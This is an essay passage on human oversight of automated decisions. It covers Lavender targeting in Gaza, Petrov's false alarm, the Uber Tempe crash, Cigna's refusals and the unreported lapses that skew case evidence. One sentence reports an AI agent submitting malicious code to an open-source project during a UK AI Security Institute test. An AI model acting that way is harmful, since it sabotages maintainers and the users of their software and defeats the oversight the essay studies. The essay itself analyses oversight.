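In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on human review of algorithmic outputs in war in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that the army used its output to choose whom to bomb.

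One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check can catch a woman whom the system has marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to one.

The figure of 20 seconds per target is an officer's recollection, so it is weaker evidence than Cigna's internal records. It also does not show that he was short of time, since sixty targets at that rate would take 20 minutes. The officers described pressure to produce more targets, but they said their commanders did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, the check was brief mainly because the army required so little checking.

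The officers said the army approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred targets by hand and finding about 90 percent correct. By their account, commanders knew that about one person in ten was wrongly marked and still did not require a closer check. Both this case and Cigna's therefore depend more on what the organisation wanted from its reviewers than on how attentive they were.

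The army rejected the account. It said that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could still have carried out 20-second reviews if they did not follow this rule, and only records of what they opened and for how long could show whether they followed it.

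Two days after the story appeared, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using artificial intelligence to identify targets. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch argued that Lavender and similar tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations and could lead the army to break the laws of war.

### People who rejected the machine's answer

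On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He could not launch anything himself, but his superiors would have had very little time to question a warning he had confirmed. He reported the warnings as a false alarm. The system had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

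In later interviews, Petrov said he doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He therefore had evidence independent of the system, as did the call workers in Pennsylvania when their software displayed faulty scores. But he said he had been far from certain.

Petrov's decision was right, but it does not show how good he was at judging warnings, because an officer who dismissed every warning would have done the same that night.

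In 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest person working with it, who had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

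The idea involves two claims, one about who gets the blame and one about how much control that person had. In Tempe, the claim about blame is largely correct for criminal law. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that such a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, as NHPR reports.

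The claim about control is harder to accept in her case. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's figures suggest that she did not need to respond instantly, because an attentive operator had at least two seconds. She also chose to look away from the road. She could not control the rest of the arrangement, including the disabled brakes, the late alert and the empty seat beside her. Although nobody could reasonably have expected her to stay fully alert through every shift, she could be expected not to watch a television programme.

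The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, identified a much wider range of causes than the court did. The guilty plea alone gives a misleading picture of why Herzberg died, and Elish's idea is a useful warning against relying on it.

The Cigna case is nearly the reverse of the one in Tempe. The doctors who signed the refusals had very little to go on, so the claim about control fits them better than it fits the Tempe operator, but most of the blame went to the company. Although ProPublica named three doctors and published their refusal totals, and patients saw a doctor's name at the bottom of the letter, the lawsuit is against Cigna, and regulators questioned the company's system.

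The kind of evidence that came out may explain who was blamed in each case. In Tempe, the most vivid evidence was a video of an operator looking down. At Cigna, it was a company spreadsheet showing that doctors had each refused tens of thousands of claims, which is hard to explain as one person's negligence. Two cases cannot confirm this explanation, but they show that the person nearest to the machine isn't always blamed.

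### Lapses and catches that nobody reports

Case reports show how a failure unfolds better than any other kind of evidence. A survey of nuclear operators would probably not have revealed that a light showed the signal sent to a valve rather than the valve's position. An experiment on attention would not have included a car that delayed its warning by a second. In each case, several weaknesses that had been harmless by themselves coincided, and investigators needed a detailed reconstruction to find them.

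Accident reconstructions depend partly on luck. At Three Mile Island, much of the information came from a recorder that the rules did not require. The manufacturer had installed it for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

Case reports cannot show how often oversight fails. If one office lets through a disastrous error once in every thousand reviews and another does so once in every million, a report on a single disaster at either office could read the same. To compare the offices, we would also need to count the reviews in which nothing went wrong, which nobody investigates.

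About 23 minutes before the crash in Tempe, on an earlier lap, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Nobody was crossing then, so nothing happened, and we know about that glance only because of the crash on the next lap. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but when an operator braked in time, the NTSB had no crash to investigate.

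Uber's own records also don't show how many of its operators broke its rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators doing so, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. But supervisors usually watched the recordings only after someone had reported a problem, and kept a record only if they found a violation.

Wrong refusals at an insurer are even easier to miss. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, which would be about 15,000 of the 300,000. If the other 285,000 paid without appealing, we could not tell from their cases how many of the refusals were mistaken. The appeals may not be typical either, because people with strong cases or large bills may be more likely to appeal.

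Successes are also missing from the record. Petrov's decision remained secret until the 1990s, although it may have prevented a nuclear war. When a caseworker notices that a risk score belongs to another family, she corrects it and nobody writes a report. Published cases therefore tend to make human oversight look worse than it is. But they also leave out the errors that nobody noticed, which makes oversight look better, and we cannot tell from the cases alone which effect is larger.

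The same problem affects claims about causes. Investigators can often explain how a particular distraction led to a particular crash, as the NTSB did, but they need information about normal trips to say how much that kind of distraction raises the risk. If operators were looking at phones in nine out of ten fatal test-car crashes, but also on nine out of ten uneventful trips, the crashes would be no evidence that phones made any difference.

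The Kemeny Commission had to look beyond the Three Mile Island accident to judge how often such accidents were likely to happen. It compared the probability of such an accident from a 1974 safety study with the more than 400 years of operation that American reactors had accumulated in total, and concluded that an accident like this one should have been expected by then.

An office that reviews algorithmic outputs could collect this kind of information more directly. If Uber had watched a random sample of its recordings and logged the uneventful ones as well as the violations, it would have known before anyone was killed roughly how often its operators looked at their phones.
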